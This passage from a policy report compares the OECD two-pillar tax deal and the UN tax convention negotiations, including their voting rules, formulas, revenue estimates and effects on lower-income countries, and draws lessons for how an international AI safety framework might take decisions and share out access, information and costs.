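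Ahmed's main complaint was about which companies the deal covered. A streaming company with worldwide revenue of 5 billion euros, for example, might sell 30 million euros' worth of subscriptions in Nigeria without having an office there. Nigeria already had a law for taxing such companies, based on their "significant economic presence". Pillar One would have given Nigeria a share of profits only from groups with more than 20 billion euros in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, so it would have received nothing from the streaming company. It might also have had to stop taxing the company under its own law, because the deal required members to withdraw "unilateral measures" even for companies outside its scope. Ahmed said that only about 100 companies met the thresholds and that fewer than half of these were of interest to Nigeria.

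She also objected to mandatory binding dispute resolution. Nigeria's constitution gives its Federal High Court exclusive jurisdiction over tax revenue disputes. She also considered international arbitration expensive and its past awards unreasonable. The deal offered developing countries an optional version, but she described that option as short-term.

Mathew Gbonjubola, who led Nigeria's negotiators, had a further objection to the OECD's revenue forecasts. He said in Nigerian Tribune's *FIRS gives reason why Nigeria is yet to sign* that the OECD had started from the size of Nigeria's economy and guessed how much its people would buy, and that his team's figures were very different. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Ahmed later repeated that the talks had not been on an equal footing. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, replied that Nigeria would collect substantially more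 by joining and that the deal was "substantially better than what we currently have", according to Accounting Today's *Nigeria snubs global tax deal*. Who was right depends partly on how much Nigeria could have collected under its own law.

Gbonjubola also said that Nigeria could have accepted Pillar Two. But members had to accept both pillars or reject both, so Nigeria could not accept Pillar Two alone. A package like this makes it harder to object to any one provision.

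The other three countries also expected to lose revenue. The deal would have ended Kenya's digital service tax of 1.5%, which raised $150,000 on sales of $10 million. According to a Kenyan account published by the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators (2021), low-income countries might gain on average, but Kenya would not. Pakistan's finance minister said the deal offered developing countries nothing (Pinner, 2021, *OECD Tax Deal Leaves Out Developing Nations, Pakistan Says*). The OECD again disagreed, telling the Pakistani newspaper The News that joining could bring Pakistan up to $150 million a year (*If it joins 136 countries’ tax deal*). The South Centre's *South Asia and the Need for Increased Tax Revenues* (Chowdhary, 2022) defended Pakistan and Sri Lanka on much the same grounds as Ahmed had given for Nigeria.

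### What the four gained by refusing

These countries kept their seats after refusing. The Kenya Revenue Authority's *What is the Inclusive Framework?* explains that Kenya stayed a member and kept taking part in the talks. Nigeria likewise said it would help develop the detailed rules. In the short run, the four countries benefited from this arrangement, since they could keep their own taxes and still comment on the rules that others had accepted.

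The pressure came afterwards, and by January 2022 the OECD had stepped up its efforts to get Kenya to sign, according to The Star's *KRA, OECD make headway on digital economy taxation* (2022). In March 2023 Kenya's new president, William Ruto, promised American business leaders that he would review the digital tax and align it with the OECD's solution. He said this followed discussions with companies in the sector, according to Mwanaspoti's *President Ruto drops digital service tax against multinationals*. A few days later, an OECD delegation held a workshop in Nigeria on the benefits of Pillar Two, and Tax Journal's *International review for May* reported signs of a shift there too.

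By refusing the OECD's deal, Pakistan kept the right to tax foreign companies that sell online to its people, and it introduced a 5% tax on goods and services bought this way. The tax remains in Pakistani law, but in 2025 Pakistan exempted foreign suppliers and gave up the revenue as part of a bilateral tariff agreement with the United States, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

None of this shows that the four changed the agreement. In July 2023 the OECD announced in *138 countries and jurisdictions agree historic milestone to implement global tax deal* (2023) that 138 members had agreed on the next steps. Nigeria had more effect by taking the argument elsewhere.

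### The African Group goes to the General Assembly

In December 2022, Nigeria put resolution 77/244 to the UN General Assembly on behalf of the African Group, which represents African states at the UN. The resolution committed governments only to discuss how to make tax cooperation more inclusive, possibly through a new agreement. After the Secretary-General reported on the options in 2023, Nigeria proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements called protocols.

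The Assembly's Economic and Financial Committee backed the plan on 22 November 2023 by 125 votes to 48. *Between Revolution and Rhetoric* (Christensen, 2024) describes how most supporters were developing countries and most opponents were OECD members. Cormann took the unusual step of issuing a statement the same day to defend the OECD's record, and a senior European Commission tax official suggested that the UN's work might be a "giant waste of time".

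A temporary committee spent 2024 drafting terms of reference for the treaty, and the Assembly adopted them late that year in resolution 79/235. Members voted separately on two disputed paragraphs, which passed by 119 to 48 with 5 abstentions and by 121 to 47 with 4, according to IISD's *UNGA Establishes Negotiating Committee for Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*. Hungary, speaking for the EU, complained that the temporary committee had not agreed on the text, and said the text should guide future negotiators without binding them. The resolution set up a negotiating committee open to every UN member, with at least three sessions a year from 2025 to 2027.

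The new committee met in New York on 3 February 2025 and elected Ramy Youssef of Egypt as its chair. Gbonjubola became a vice-chair. The same day, the American delegate said that the treaty's goals were inconsistent with US priorities and that the United States would oppose the result. The American delegation then walked out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

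### Two voting thresholds for one treaty

The remaining delegations spent most of the week on how to take decisions. The African Group wanted a simple majority whenever consensus failed, so that opponents could not stall until time ran out. The EU wanted consensus. Mexico and Norway proposed a compromise in *Decision-making on matters of substance* (United Nations, 2025) under which members would first exhaust every effort to agree and could then decide by a two-thirds vote.

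Developing countries disagreed on how decisions should be taken. The Bahamas called for a simple majority, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, also a small Caribbean state, asked for "consensus and outstretched hands". China and India sought a compromise. Singapore, which is rich but outside the OECD, warned that few countries would adopt rules passed by a simple majority.

On the last day, France proposed an amendment that would have required consensus for everything. It spoke also for Britain, Italy, Malta and the Czech Republic. Ghana called for a vote, and the amendment failed by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. The committee then accepted the chair's own text without objection. The United Nations' *Draft decision submitted by the Chair* (2025) contains these rules:

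| What the committee is deciding | What it takes if consensus fails |
|---|---|
| The framework convention | A majority of members present and voting |
| A protocol | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Whether a question is one of substance | A majority of members present and voting |

The two-thirds rule covers only the protocols, as Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* and the accounting firm EY (2025) both confirm. For the convention, the decision only recalls rule 161 of the General Assembly, which lets a committee decide by simple majority. Because the decision does not state this threshold itself, some summaries wrongly give two-thirds for everything.

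UN rules do not count abstentions as votes, so 140 votes counted on France's amendment. At that turnout, adopting the convention would take 71 votes and adopting a protocol would take 94. The African Group and its allies had 98, four more than a protocol would need. They also won a little over 70% of the vote in 2023 and 2024. They can probably pass the convention whenever they choose, but a handful of defections could defeat a protocol.

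Canada asked why the convention should have the lower threshold when it was "the gateway" to the whole system. Singapore also wanted an explanation. One possible reason is that the protocols will contain the most specific tax rules, so governments are more cautious about them. Japan and Israel dissociated themselves from the outcome, and Japan said it would reconsider its future part in the talks.

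### The draft treaty in December 2026

In July 2026 the committee's co-leads published negotiating drafts of the convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and the other on preventing and resolving tax disputes. Governments discussed the drafts in New York from 3 to 13 August and began to work through them line by line. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called this an important procedural gain for the African negotiators but no breakthrough on substance. A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says this draft met some of the governments' demands but left several of the most important questions open.

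The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more are due in 2027, and the committee should submit the final texts to the General Assembly that September (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

The next table covers the convention's most disputed articles. The wording of Articles 5 to 7 comes from the July draft, as described in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026). The positions on the other three are those governments took in Nairobi, according to Tax Justice Network's live updates page, *UN tax convention* (2025).

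| Article | What the draft does | What governments dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 5, taxing rights | Bases a fair division on each country's "real economic contribution", with or without a physical presence there | The African Group finds this vague and wants one factor, such as the location of the market, to be enough |
| 6, very rich individuals | Commits countries to "explore" joint approaches to taxing them | The African Group wants "develop and implement" |
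| 7, illicit financial flows | Counts tax avoidance as well as evasion | The African Group supports it, while Ireland and others object that avoidance can be legal |
| 8, harmful tax practices | Commits countries to explore measures against them | The African Group wants "adopt"; Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria oppose this |
| 10, administrative help | Lists ways for tax offices to assist each other | Norway, Britain and Germany say an existing convention already covers this |
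| 11, exchange of information | Gives the subject its own article | France, Germany, Switzerland and others question the need for one; India, Brazil and the African Group defend it |

Article 5 revives the G24's 2019 demand for taxing rights that do not depend on a local office. For now it states a principle, without the detail needed to calculate tax. Article 7 and the topic of the services protocol also reflect developing-country demands. The many disputes over single verbs matter because a government that has promised to "explore" something can keep its promise without changing any law.

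A coalition of over 100 civil society groups and trade unions complained that the convention still lacked provisions to tax multinationals fairly and make them publish their accounts country by country. The coalition also warned that both protocols rely heavily on existing transfer pricing rules and bilateral treaties, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026).

A more important argument may be about who decides after 2027. To manage the convention, the draft creates a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the countries that join. Logan Wort, a former head of ATAF who takes part in the talks, told Fabricius that adopting a treaty would move rulemaking from a body where Africa had "a seat and no vote" to one where every member has both. But he thinks the change would matter little unless the Conference can decide by majority vote. In Nairobi, Ireland, speaking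 for all 27 EU members, asked for "broad-based consensus" at the Conference. The EU also wants optional protocols, and wants countries to be able to keep their existing international commitments.

Wort would also like the convention to override conflicting clauses in bilateral treaties automatically. Otherwise, an African country that won a new taxing right at the UN might have to renegotiate it with each richer treaty partner, usually from a weak position.

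### A weaker text or fewer members

The OECD countries' best argument for consensus is that a treaty adopted by vote still binds only the states that join it. Germany told the committee that without a strong consensus, countries might not sign or carry out the result. Switzerland feared a "fragmented" system, in which companies face one set of rules in the countries that joined and another elsewhere. Singapore raised a related concern, that some states might want to join but find the rules too hard to apply. These countries also have an interest in the present rules, which consensus would make harder to change, but their prediction may still be right.

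They have some historical support. Christensen cites the historian Nikki Teo's work on the decades after the Second World War, when developing countries had enough votes to pass UN resolutions but could not make reluctant rich states carry them out.

Ghana, speaking for the African Group, answered that a consensus rule would stall the work and keep developing countries "at the periphery" of decisions. Kenya said that consensus was desirable but that its absence should not cause delay. The African case is strengthened by the events of 2021, when Nigeria objected at every stage under a consensus rule but did not stop the deal. African governments could reasonably conclude that consensus restrained them and not the United States.

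One UN vote changed later tax treaties, including some with rich countries. If a Zambian mine pays a foreign engineering firm $2 million for technical advice, Zambia can tax none of it under the OECD's model treaty unless the firm has a real presence there. In 2014 the UN's tax committee, 25 experts who serve as individuals, voted to add an article to the UN's model treaty that lets the source country tax such fees. At a rate of 10%, Zambia would collect $200,000. OECD members widely opposed the idea, but Christensen reports that 39% of the treaties signed between lower-income and OECD countries since 2017 have allowed a tax of this kind, up from 21% in the previous decade.

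Other causes may have contributed to that rise, and most of the new treaties still lack such a tax. But the vote gave negotiators from lower-income countries a respected text that they could propose even if OECD countries had not approved the text first. A vote on a model treaty is easier to win than one on a binding convention, because no government is bound by the model unless it chooses to be.

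Any government can refuse to sign an agreement, whatever the voting rule. Under consensus, powerful states can block a draft until it is weakened, and the weaker text then applies to everyone. Under majority voting, they can refuse to sign the finished text, so it can stay strong but covers fewer countries. Daniel Witt, who heads a tax and investment centre in Washington, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OECD, UN Should Align on Pro-Growth International Tax Reforms* (2026) that the need for national consent should discourage radical proposals in either forum. He also finds it hard to imagine the UN negotiating a separate arrangement with the United States, as the OECD did in January 2026. Witt counts the OECD's flexibility as an advantage of having two forums, but it may look more like the problem to a country that has to follow rules from which American companies have won relief.

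Voting also doesn't make up for a delegation's lack of specialists. A lower-income country has the same vote as Germany at the UN, but it may still have to vote on a text that it has had no time to study. Several officials told Cadzow and colleagues that they worried about the UN secretariat's resources and technical ability. One official from a French-speaking country said that their country had a developed tax relationship with the OECD but "only" a diplomatic one with the UN. Another hoped the UN could make the meetings "less stressful".

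### Which rule would suit an AI safety standard?

In tax, a majority can achieve something without the cooperation of the countries it has outvoted. When a Kenyan bank pays an American company 1 million dollars for software, Kenya can order the bank to withhold, say, 50,000 dollars in tax before the money leaves the country. A bilateral treaty might forbid this, and the United States might retaliate, but Kenya's tax office does not need the American government's help to collect.

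Most of a frontier safety standard works differently. If 130 countries voted to require that every frontier model be tested for help with pathogens before release, and the United States and China stayed out, Kenya could not run the test itself, because it has neither the unreleased model nor the secret test material. It could ban models that had not passed, but its own users would lose access while someone planning an attack could still use the model elsewhere. A large market such as the EU could do more by making the test a condition of sale. But it could not easily regulate a model that a developer uses only internally, or make an American laboratory protect its weights from theft.

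For duties like these, a majority that does not include the host states is close to useless, and the OECD countries' argument about participation is even stronger in AI than in tax. But the risk of a diluted text is also greater. If either host can block a text, "developers shall test" may become "developers should explore testing where appropriate". The Paris Declaration already contains wording much like the second version about independent evaluation.

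How much dilution is acceptable depends on the duty. If a consensus text gives developers 30 days instead of three to report a serious incident, governments still get reports from every company, but later. But if it lets developers skip a pathogen test whenever they judge it inappropriate, the countries that signed may be worse off than with no text, because they may believe that somebody has checked.

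Consensus would not necessarily bring the hosts in, because a government that does not want an agreement can refuse it under any rule. The United States left the tax talks three days before the committee adopted its voting rules, and its delegate said it objected to the goals of the treaty. It also stayed away from the UN's AI Dialogue, which cannot bind anyone.

A sensible AI body would therefore choose its decision rule according to who has to act on the decision. Members could vote by majority on what they can do themselves, such as setting the topics of the next meeting, the languages in a shared set of tests, or the risks its scientists should study. Lower-income countries have the numbers to win such votes. Duties that only the United States or China can enforce would need both states' consent, through either consensus or a double majority that counts the hosts separately. The UN tax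 committee's rule is useful here because it requires members to seek consensus while "taking into account the available timeframe". A deadline would at least force a host state to refuse openly instead of delaying.

This arrangement would give lower-income countries real power over the agenda but very little over the central duties. They could add a test in Hausa to the list, but an American or Chinese developer would still have to agree to run it or be ordered to by its own government. To secure either, lower-income countries would need to offer the developers' home countries something besides their votes.

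## What the two pillars gave lower-income countries

A country has the most influence when it changes who gains from a rule. The two-pillar tax agreement of 2021 is a good place to look for such influence because both pillars divide money by formula, so anyone can estimate what a given country stood to receive. Pillar One has never taken effect, while Pillar Two, the 15% minimum tax, is in force in dozens of countries.

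### Amount A, a share of very large profits

The main part of Pillar One, known as Amount A, applies only to groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. It leaves the first 10% of margin alone and moves a quarter of the rest to the countries where the customers are. As Barake and Le Pouhaër set out in *Tax Revenue from Pillar One Amount A* (2023), the formula is:

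*Profit to reallocate = 25% × (group profit − 10% × group revenue)*

Suppose a phone maker has revenue of €40 billion and a profit of €8 billion. Subtracting 10% of revenue, or €4 billion, leaves €4 billion of residual profit. Countries divide a quarter of that, €1 billion, according to sales. A lower-income country with 0.2% of sales, or €80 million, could tax €2 million of profit. At a rate of 30%, it would collect €600,000.

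The formula the G24 proposed in 2019 was much more generous. In the earlier example of a video platform with $40 million of sales in Ghana and a 20% margin, the G24's method would have let Ghana tax $4 million of profit. Amount A would let it tax $1 million, and only if the platform's worldwide revenue exceeded €20 billion.

Other countries have to give up their claim to the reallocated profit so that the phone maker isn't taxed on it twice. The burden would fall mostly on places where a group reports high profits relative to its payroll and equipment, as groups typically do in tax havens. The OECD (2023) estimated that about 70% of the reallocated taxing rights would come from "investment hubs", where the stock of inward foreign investment exceeds 150% of GDP. Small and poorer countries would rarely have to give anything up.

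Amount A also leaves out mining and oil, which suits countries that export them. Otherwise, a country with a copper mine might have had to share the mine's profits with the countries that buy the copper.

### The price of Amount A

In return, countries that joined would have had to abolish their digital services taxes and promise not to introduce new ones. A digital services tax takes a small percentage of a foreign company's local revenue, so the tax office doesn't need to know the company's profit. Barake and Le Pouhaër counted about 36 countries that had proposed or introduced a digital tax. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) lists preventing the spread of these taxes as one of Pillar One's purposes.

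If the company in the example sold online services instead of phones, Kenya's 1.5% digital tax would have raised €1.2 million on sales of €80 million, twice what Amount A would bring in at a 30% tax rate. The two would raise the same amount only if the company's worldwide margin were 30%. But Amount A would also have covered makers of phones, medicines and soft drinks, which a digital tax does not, so whether a country gained overall depended on what its people bought and from which companies.

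Alexander Klemm of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued in 2023 that developing countries would give up little because digital taxes brought them extremely little revenue, according to Agence Europe's *Tax reform of multinationals would raise $200 billion in tax revenue worldwide*. But current revenue is a poor guide to the value of a tax on a growing industry. Brookings' 2022 commentary *The new global tax deal is bad for development* objected that poorer countries would permanently surrender taxing rights for a "completely uncertain" return. Barake and Le Pouhaër consider Amount A a milestone because it divides profits by formula on a global scale, but they found that it would not necessarily raise more revenue than digital taxes.

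The OECD released the text of the treaty in October 2023, and it remains unsigned. By April 2026 the talks had stalled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reported that in May the G7 countries said they hoped for a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year. On 30 October, the OECD said members had asked it for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Lower-income countries have so far received nothing from Amount A, and the treaty's ban on digital taxes has never bound them.

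### Amount B, a simpler price for local sales work

Amount B, the simplified pricing method for routine marketing and distribution, replaces the search for comparable companies with a standard return. Suppose the phone maker has a subsidiary in Zambia that buys phones from the group and sells them to shops. If the subsidiary sells $50 million of phones and the group's prices leave it a margin of 1%, Zambia can tax $500,000 of profit. With a standard return of, say, 3%, Zambia could tax $1.5 million, and a small tax office could check the figure in an afternoon. The profit from the brand and the technology would still go elsewhere. A country can also lose revenue if the standard return is lower than the return a good audit would have found.

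Amount B survived when the talks on Amount A collapsed. In April 2026 the OECD was still running workshops and helping countries introduce Amount B, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026).

### How the minimum tax works

Pillar Two covers every multinational group with annual revenue above €750 million, many more companies than Amount A covers. A tax office calculates a group's effective rate in a country by dividing the tax the group pays there by the profit it makes there. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax on its profit there, minus a carve-out for real activity. In the first year, the carve-out equals 10% of the group's local payroll plus 8% of the value of its local buildings and machines. Both rates fall to 5% over ten years.

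*Top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − carve-out)*

Suppose a clothing group makes a profit of $100 million in a host country and pays $5 million in tax there. Its effective rate is 5%, ten points below the 15% minimum. If its local payroll is $120 million and its factories are worth $100 million, the first-year carve-out exempts $20 million of profit from the top-up tax, $12 million for payroll and $8 million for factories. The top-up tax is therefore 10% of the remaining $80 million, or $8 million. The group pays $13 million in total, a rate of 13%, so a company with real factories can still pay less than the 15% minimum. By the tenth year, the same payroll and factories would exempt only $11 million, and the top-up tax would be $8.9 million.

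The rules also determine which government collects the $8 million. As EY (2025) explains in an alert on Kenya's new law, the host country has the first claim if it has passed a domestic top-up tax. If it hasn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it from the parent company. If neither acts, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

| Has the host passed a domestic top-up tax? | Has the headquarters country passed its rule? | Host collects | Headquarters country collects | Other countries collect |
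|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | $13 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| No | Yes | $5 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| No | No | $5 million | Nothing | Up to $8 million |

If every country applies these rules, the clothing group pays $13 million whatever the host does. A host that offers a tax holiday to attract the factory therefore gives most of the benefit to another government. ATAF warned its members about this in February 2026, according to ENSafrica's *Africa tax in brief*. Since January, American groups have been exempt from the top-up taxes charged by headquarters and third countries, but they still owe any domestic top-up tax a host has passed.

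A host country can't avoid the problem by staying out of the Inclusive Framework. A German parent company may owe Germany a top-up tax on a low-taxed subsidiary even if the subsidiary's government never joined the framework, took part in the talks or endorsed the deal.

### The 9% rule for payments to low-tax affiliates

Pillar Two also includes the "subject to tax rule", which covers interest, royalties and certain other payments between related companies, such as the drinks group's $15 million brand fee. If the receiving country taxes such a payment at less than 9%, the source country can tax it up to that level.

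The drinks group's brand company is in a country with no corporate tax. If a treaty now prevents the source country from taxing the fee, the rule would let that country collect 9%, or $1.35 million. If the brand company's own government charged 5%, the source country could add 4%, or $600,000. At a corporate tax rate of 30%, the fee costs the source country $4.5 million a year, so even $1.35 million would recover less than a third of the loss. The rule also helps only where a treaty restricts the source country, because a government without such a treaty can already tax the fee under its own law.

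Members of the Inclusive Framework with rates below 9% promised to add the rule to their treaties whenever a developing country asks. The OECD predicted in *New treaty advances Pillar Two global minimum tax* (2024) that this would make a "real tangible difference". It drew up a multilateral convention that can amend many treaties at once, so that countries do not have to renegotiate each one. Nine countries signed the convention in September 2024 and ten more said they intended to, according to EY's *OECD holds signing ceremony for the STTR MLI* (2024).

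Progress since then has been slow. San Marino became the first country to ratify the convention on 11 December 2025, according to Transfer Pricing News' *San Marino ratifies Pillar Two Subject to Tax Rule*. Romania passed a ratification law in April 2026 and, according to the tax news site Regfollower, Albania published one in May. Even after ratification, the convention changes a bilateral treaty only if both partners have listed that treaty, as Crowe's *Ratification of the Multilateral Convention* explains. A lower-income country can therefore ratify the convention and list a treaty but still have to wait for its low-tax partner to list it too.

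### How much money economists expected

In 2020 the OECD expected Amount A to bring countries a total of $5–12 billion a year. By January 2023 its forecast had risen to $13–36 billion, according to *Revenue impact of international tax reform better than expected*. Large companies had become more profitable, the OECD had better data, and the design of Amount A had changed.

The OECD (2024) expected Pillar Two to raise $155–192 billion a year, a third of it from companies shifting less profit. That was down from a central estimate of $220 billion the year before, according to the Fair Tax Foundation's *Latest analysis of impact of 15% Global Minimum Tax on large multinationals*. Regfollower reports the OECD's split between developed and developing economies. The EU Tax Observatory's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Tax* (2021) gives figures for individual countries.

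| Estimate | Data and assumptions | Extra tax a year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount A: Barake and Le Pouhaër, March 2023 | 69 groups; 2020 profits; companies do not change their behaviour | €15.6 billion | Developed countries gain 0.17% of all their taxes, developing countries 0.15% |
| Amount A: OECD, October 2023 | 106 groups; 2021 profits; final treaty text | $17.4–31.7 billion | Low-income countries gain most as a share of corporate tax |
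| Pillar Two: EU Tax Observatory, October 2021 | Before carve-outs; most gains go to headquarters countries | No world total given here | United States €57 billion, China €6 billion, South Africa €4 billion, Brazil €1.5 billion |
| Pillar Two: Brookings, 2022 | Total based on early estimates | $150 billion | G7 countries get 60% |
| Pillar Two: OECD, January 2024 | 2017–2020 data; 70–100% of members adopt all the rules, apart from some zero-tax countries | $155–192 billion | Developed economies gain 5.1–8% of corporate tax, developing economies 3.6–7.8% |

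The two estimates for Amount A seem to conflict on whether poorer countries gain relatively more. One reason is that the OECD took a simple average across the countries in each income group, so a very small economy with a large percentage gain counts as much as a big one. The OECD also included a provision that sends some hard-to-trace profit to poorer countries, which Barake and Le Pouhaër left out of their main scenario. Neither estimate suggests that Amount A would have transformed public finances in lower-income countries. By Barake and Le Pouhaër's figures, a developing country that collected $10 billion in taxes would have gained about $15 million.

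The disagreement over Pillar Two is mostly about which government collects the top-up tax. The 2021 and 2022 figures reflect a system in which headquarters countries collect most of it, and most large groups are headquartered in rich countries. The OECD later assumed in its model that many host countries would pass domestic top-up taxes, which moves revenue towards them. Klemm expected every country to gain from reduced profit shifting, so even a host country that collected no top-up tax would benefit.

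The OECD's assumptions look too optimistic. Its model assumed that 70 per cent of the Inclusive Framework's 147 members, or about 103 countries, would adopt the rules. In May 2026 Britain recognised 26 territories with a qualifying headquarters rule and 27 with a domestic top-up tax, according to Regfollower. More countries have passed laws that Britain has not yet recognised, but the total is well short of what the model assumed. The model also predates the exemption for American groups.

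### Who has adopted the minimum tax

Kenya refused to endorse the two-pillar deal in 2021 but passed a domestic top-up tax in December 2024. It did not adopt the rules for headquarters countries and third countries, as the University of Nairobi (2026) noted in a letter. This was sensible for a country that hosts many foreign subsidiaries and few large parent companies. The first payments were due on 30 April 2026 for companies with a December year-end, according to Kenya's Sharp Daily.

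The administrative work took longer. Kenya published the regulations for the tax on 18 September 2026, and its revenue authority was still asking the companies concerned to identify themselves by 30 November, according to the *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026). Nigeria, another of the four countries that refused in 2021, published regulations for a similar tax in November. According to the tracker, these set the revenue threshold at 750 million euros, while the underlying law sets it at 750 million pounds. Any country could make such a mistake, but it gives companies grounds for dispute and specialists more work.

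Zimbabwe's new top-up tax rules took effect on 1 January 2026, Regfollower reported. The Philippines was still preparing for a proposed law in June (Magsaysay, 2026, *BIR prepares for global minimum tax*). Among larger emerging markets, Brazil has a top-up tax and was consulting in November on a simpler way to calculate it. Malaysia expects to open its online filing system in early 2027.

No lower-income government appears to have published its receipts yet, so the gains are unknown. Many African countries have corporate tax rates of 25–30%, well above the minimum, so they will collect a top-up mainly from companies they have given special incentives. Achim Pross, a senior OECD tax official, said in January 2026 that the tax offered developing countries revenue and a chance to "rethink tax incentives". Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Makes Case for Developing Countries to Adopt Minimum Tax* (2026)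 reports that he also promised further simplification.

Rich countries with low taxes have much more to collect. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Multinationals report very large profits in Ireland, and the Irish government keeps the extra tax on them because the host country has first claim to it. Some of those profits came from sales in poorer countries, which receive none of this money.

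### Did lower-income countries win these concessions?

Developing countries have so far received the least revenue from the provisions they deserve the most credit for. The best evidence of their influence concerns Amount B, which one of the OECD's own drafters credited to them, but it is too early to know how much tax it has raised.

Lower-income countries also seem to have won real changes to the text of Amount A. In 2023 the OECD credited low- and middle-income countries with securing the lower sales threshold for small economies, their exemption from giving tax relief, and the provision for profits that companies cannot trace to final customers. That last provision would send up to 5% of Amount A to low-income and lower-middle-income countries, divided according to GDP. It is hard to see which rich country would have asked for that. The OECD also credited them with placing most of the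 relief burden on tax havens, but Germany and France had the same interest. None of these changes has produced revenue, because Amount A has not taken effect.

The subject to tax rule gives source countries a right that headquarters countries have little reason to want for themselves, so IISD's claim that African countries secured its inclusion is fairly plausible. But the rule has probably raised almost no revenue so far, because so few countries have ratified the convention.

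The host country's first claim on top-up taxes may bring Kenya money, but there is little evidence that Kenya or its allies won it. In 2022 the Brookings commentary still listed rich countries' "first choice" of these taxes among poorer countries' grievances. The OECD did not include the host's first claim even in its generous list of developing countries' successes in October 2021. Ireland and other wealthy low-tax hosts had at least as much to gain from it.

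The first claim is also less of a concession than it sounds. Kenya could already tax a company in Nairobi at 15% or more without the OECD's permission, but governments held back because they feared investors would go to a country with lower taxes. The minimum tax reduces that risk because the investor may owe the difference elsewhere anyway, so Kenya's gain comes mostly from other countries' decisions to adopt the rules. The OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, stressed that the January 2026 package protected first taxing rights for developing countries. ATAF's approval of that protection shows that the result suited African governments, but they might have got the same result without asking.

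The carve-out for real activity is harder to classify as a gain or a loss. The OECD counted it among developing countries' successes because it lets them keep offering incentives for factories, but the EU Tax Observatory estimated that carve-outs would reduce first-year revenue by 23%. A finance ministry that wants revenue and an investment agency that wants factories could reasonably disagree about whether the carve-out benefited their country.

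### What an AI framework would share out

An AI safety framework would raise little or no tax, but it would still distribute things of value, most obviously access to models. A rule that delayed a powerful model's release until developers had tested it in each market might protect users in Malawi or leave hospitals there waiting years for a useful tool. The framework would also determine who may examine a model before release. Unlike the same tax revenue, the chance to use or test a model can go to both Ireland and Kenya, although security limits how many testers a developer will admit.

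Safety information includes test results, incident reports and warnings about new methods of attack. Under tax rules, large multinationals must report their profits, taxes and activity in each country, usually to their home government, which shares the report with other tax offices. The OECD acknowledged that in 2021 only three developing countries could receive these reports from abroad. Many lacked the necessary laws or could not meet the confidentiality standard, and some doubted they had the staff to use the reports. Participation has grown since, but AI incidents leave less time to catch up. If an AI agent exploits a flaw in hospital software used in both California and Tanzania, Tanzanian hospitals need the warning within hours. A framework could require strict security for the technical details of the attack and still send every government a short notice naming the software to update.

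The framework would also determine who bears the costs of compliance. Pillar Two's threshold of €750 million exempts small companies, and a threshold based on computing power would similarly exempt a Nairobi start-up that builds a small model. But developers may pass on the cost of testing or leave a market. If a safety test in a local language cost $200,000, a developer would hardly notice the expense in India but might stop selling in a country where it earns $100,000 a year. Governments would have costs too, since their staff would have to read the reports and answer developers' questions.

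Help after an incident may matter most to countries with few engineers. If someone uses an AI agent to shut down a hospital network in Lusaka, the Zambian government will need money to pay for the damage and people who can restore the systems. It will also need the developer to suspend the attacker's account and hand over records of what the agent did. The OECD supports Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which sends experienced auditors to help developing countries, and an AI framework could send engineers in much the same way.

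AI developers' records are harder to obtain than the top-up tax. Kenya can collect the tax under its own law because the company has a business there. Zambia could pass a law requiring AI developers to hand over their records, but a developer with no office, staff or bank account in the country could ignore it. A treaty promise of help would then have much the same weakness as the subject-to-tax rule, which brings in nothing until the other country acts.

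## Who has to comply and who is exempted

Zambia has few ways to make a foreign AI developer follow its laws, but richer countries have several ways to make small states follow tax rules. They review each other's tax laws, publish the results and can raise taxes on payments to places that fail the review. But in January 2026, the Inclusive Framework agreed to exempt American companies from part of its minimum tax.

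### Four standards and a blacklist

Every country that joins the Inclusive Framework commits to four minimum standards from the 2015 BEPS package. Officials from other member countries review how well it carries them out, and the OECD publishes the results.

| Standard | What a member has to do | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tax practices | Change or abolish special low-tax regimes that require no real activity, and tell other countries about certain private tax rulings | Each regime, and whether the country shares its rulings |
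| Treaty shopping | Add clauses to its treaties that stop companies routing income through a country only to use its treaty | How many of its treaties contain the clauses |
| Country-by-country reporting | Make large groups based there report their profits, taxes and activity in each country | Its laws, data sharing and protection of confidential information |
| Dispute resolution | Let companies ask two tax offices to settle a case of double taxation | How long cases take, and comments from treaty partners |

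The standard on treaty shopping can benefit a lower-income country. Suppose a drinks group routes a $10 million dividend through a country whose treaty lowers the source country's tax from 15% to 5%. The source country loses $1 million, and the clause required by the standard would let it refuse the lower rate. The standard on tax disputes is more of a burden because negotiating with a richer country's tax office takes specialists. A developing country with few such disputes can postpone its review under that standard.

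A bad review can lead to a country being put on the European Union's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, though the OECD does not fine countries for one. The EU adopted its first list, with 17 names, in December 2017. Countries can be listed for sharing too little tax information, offering harmful tax regimes or failing to carry out the BEPS standards. EU governments have since agreed to penalise listed places, for example by refusing tax deductions for payments made there or taxing the payments more heavily.

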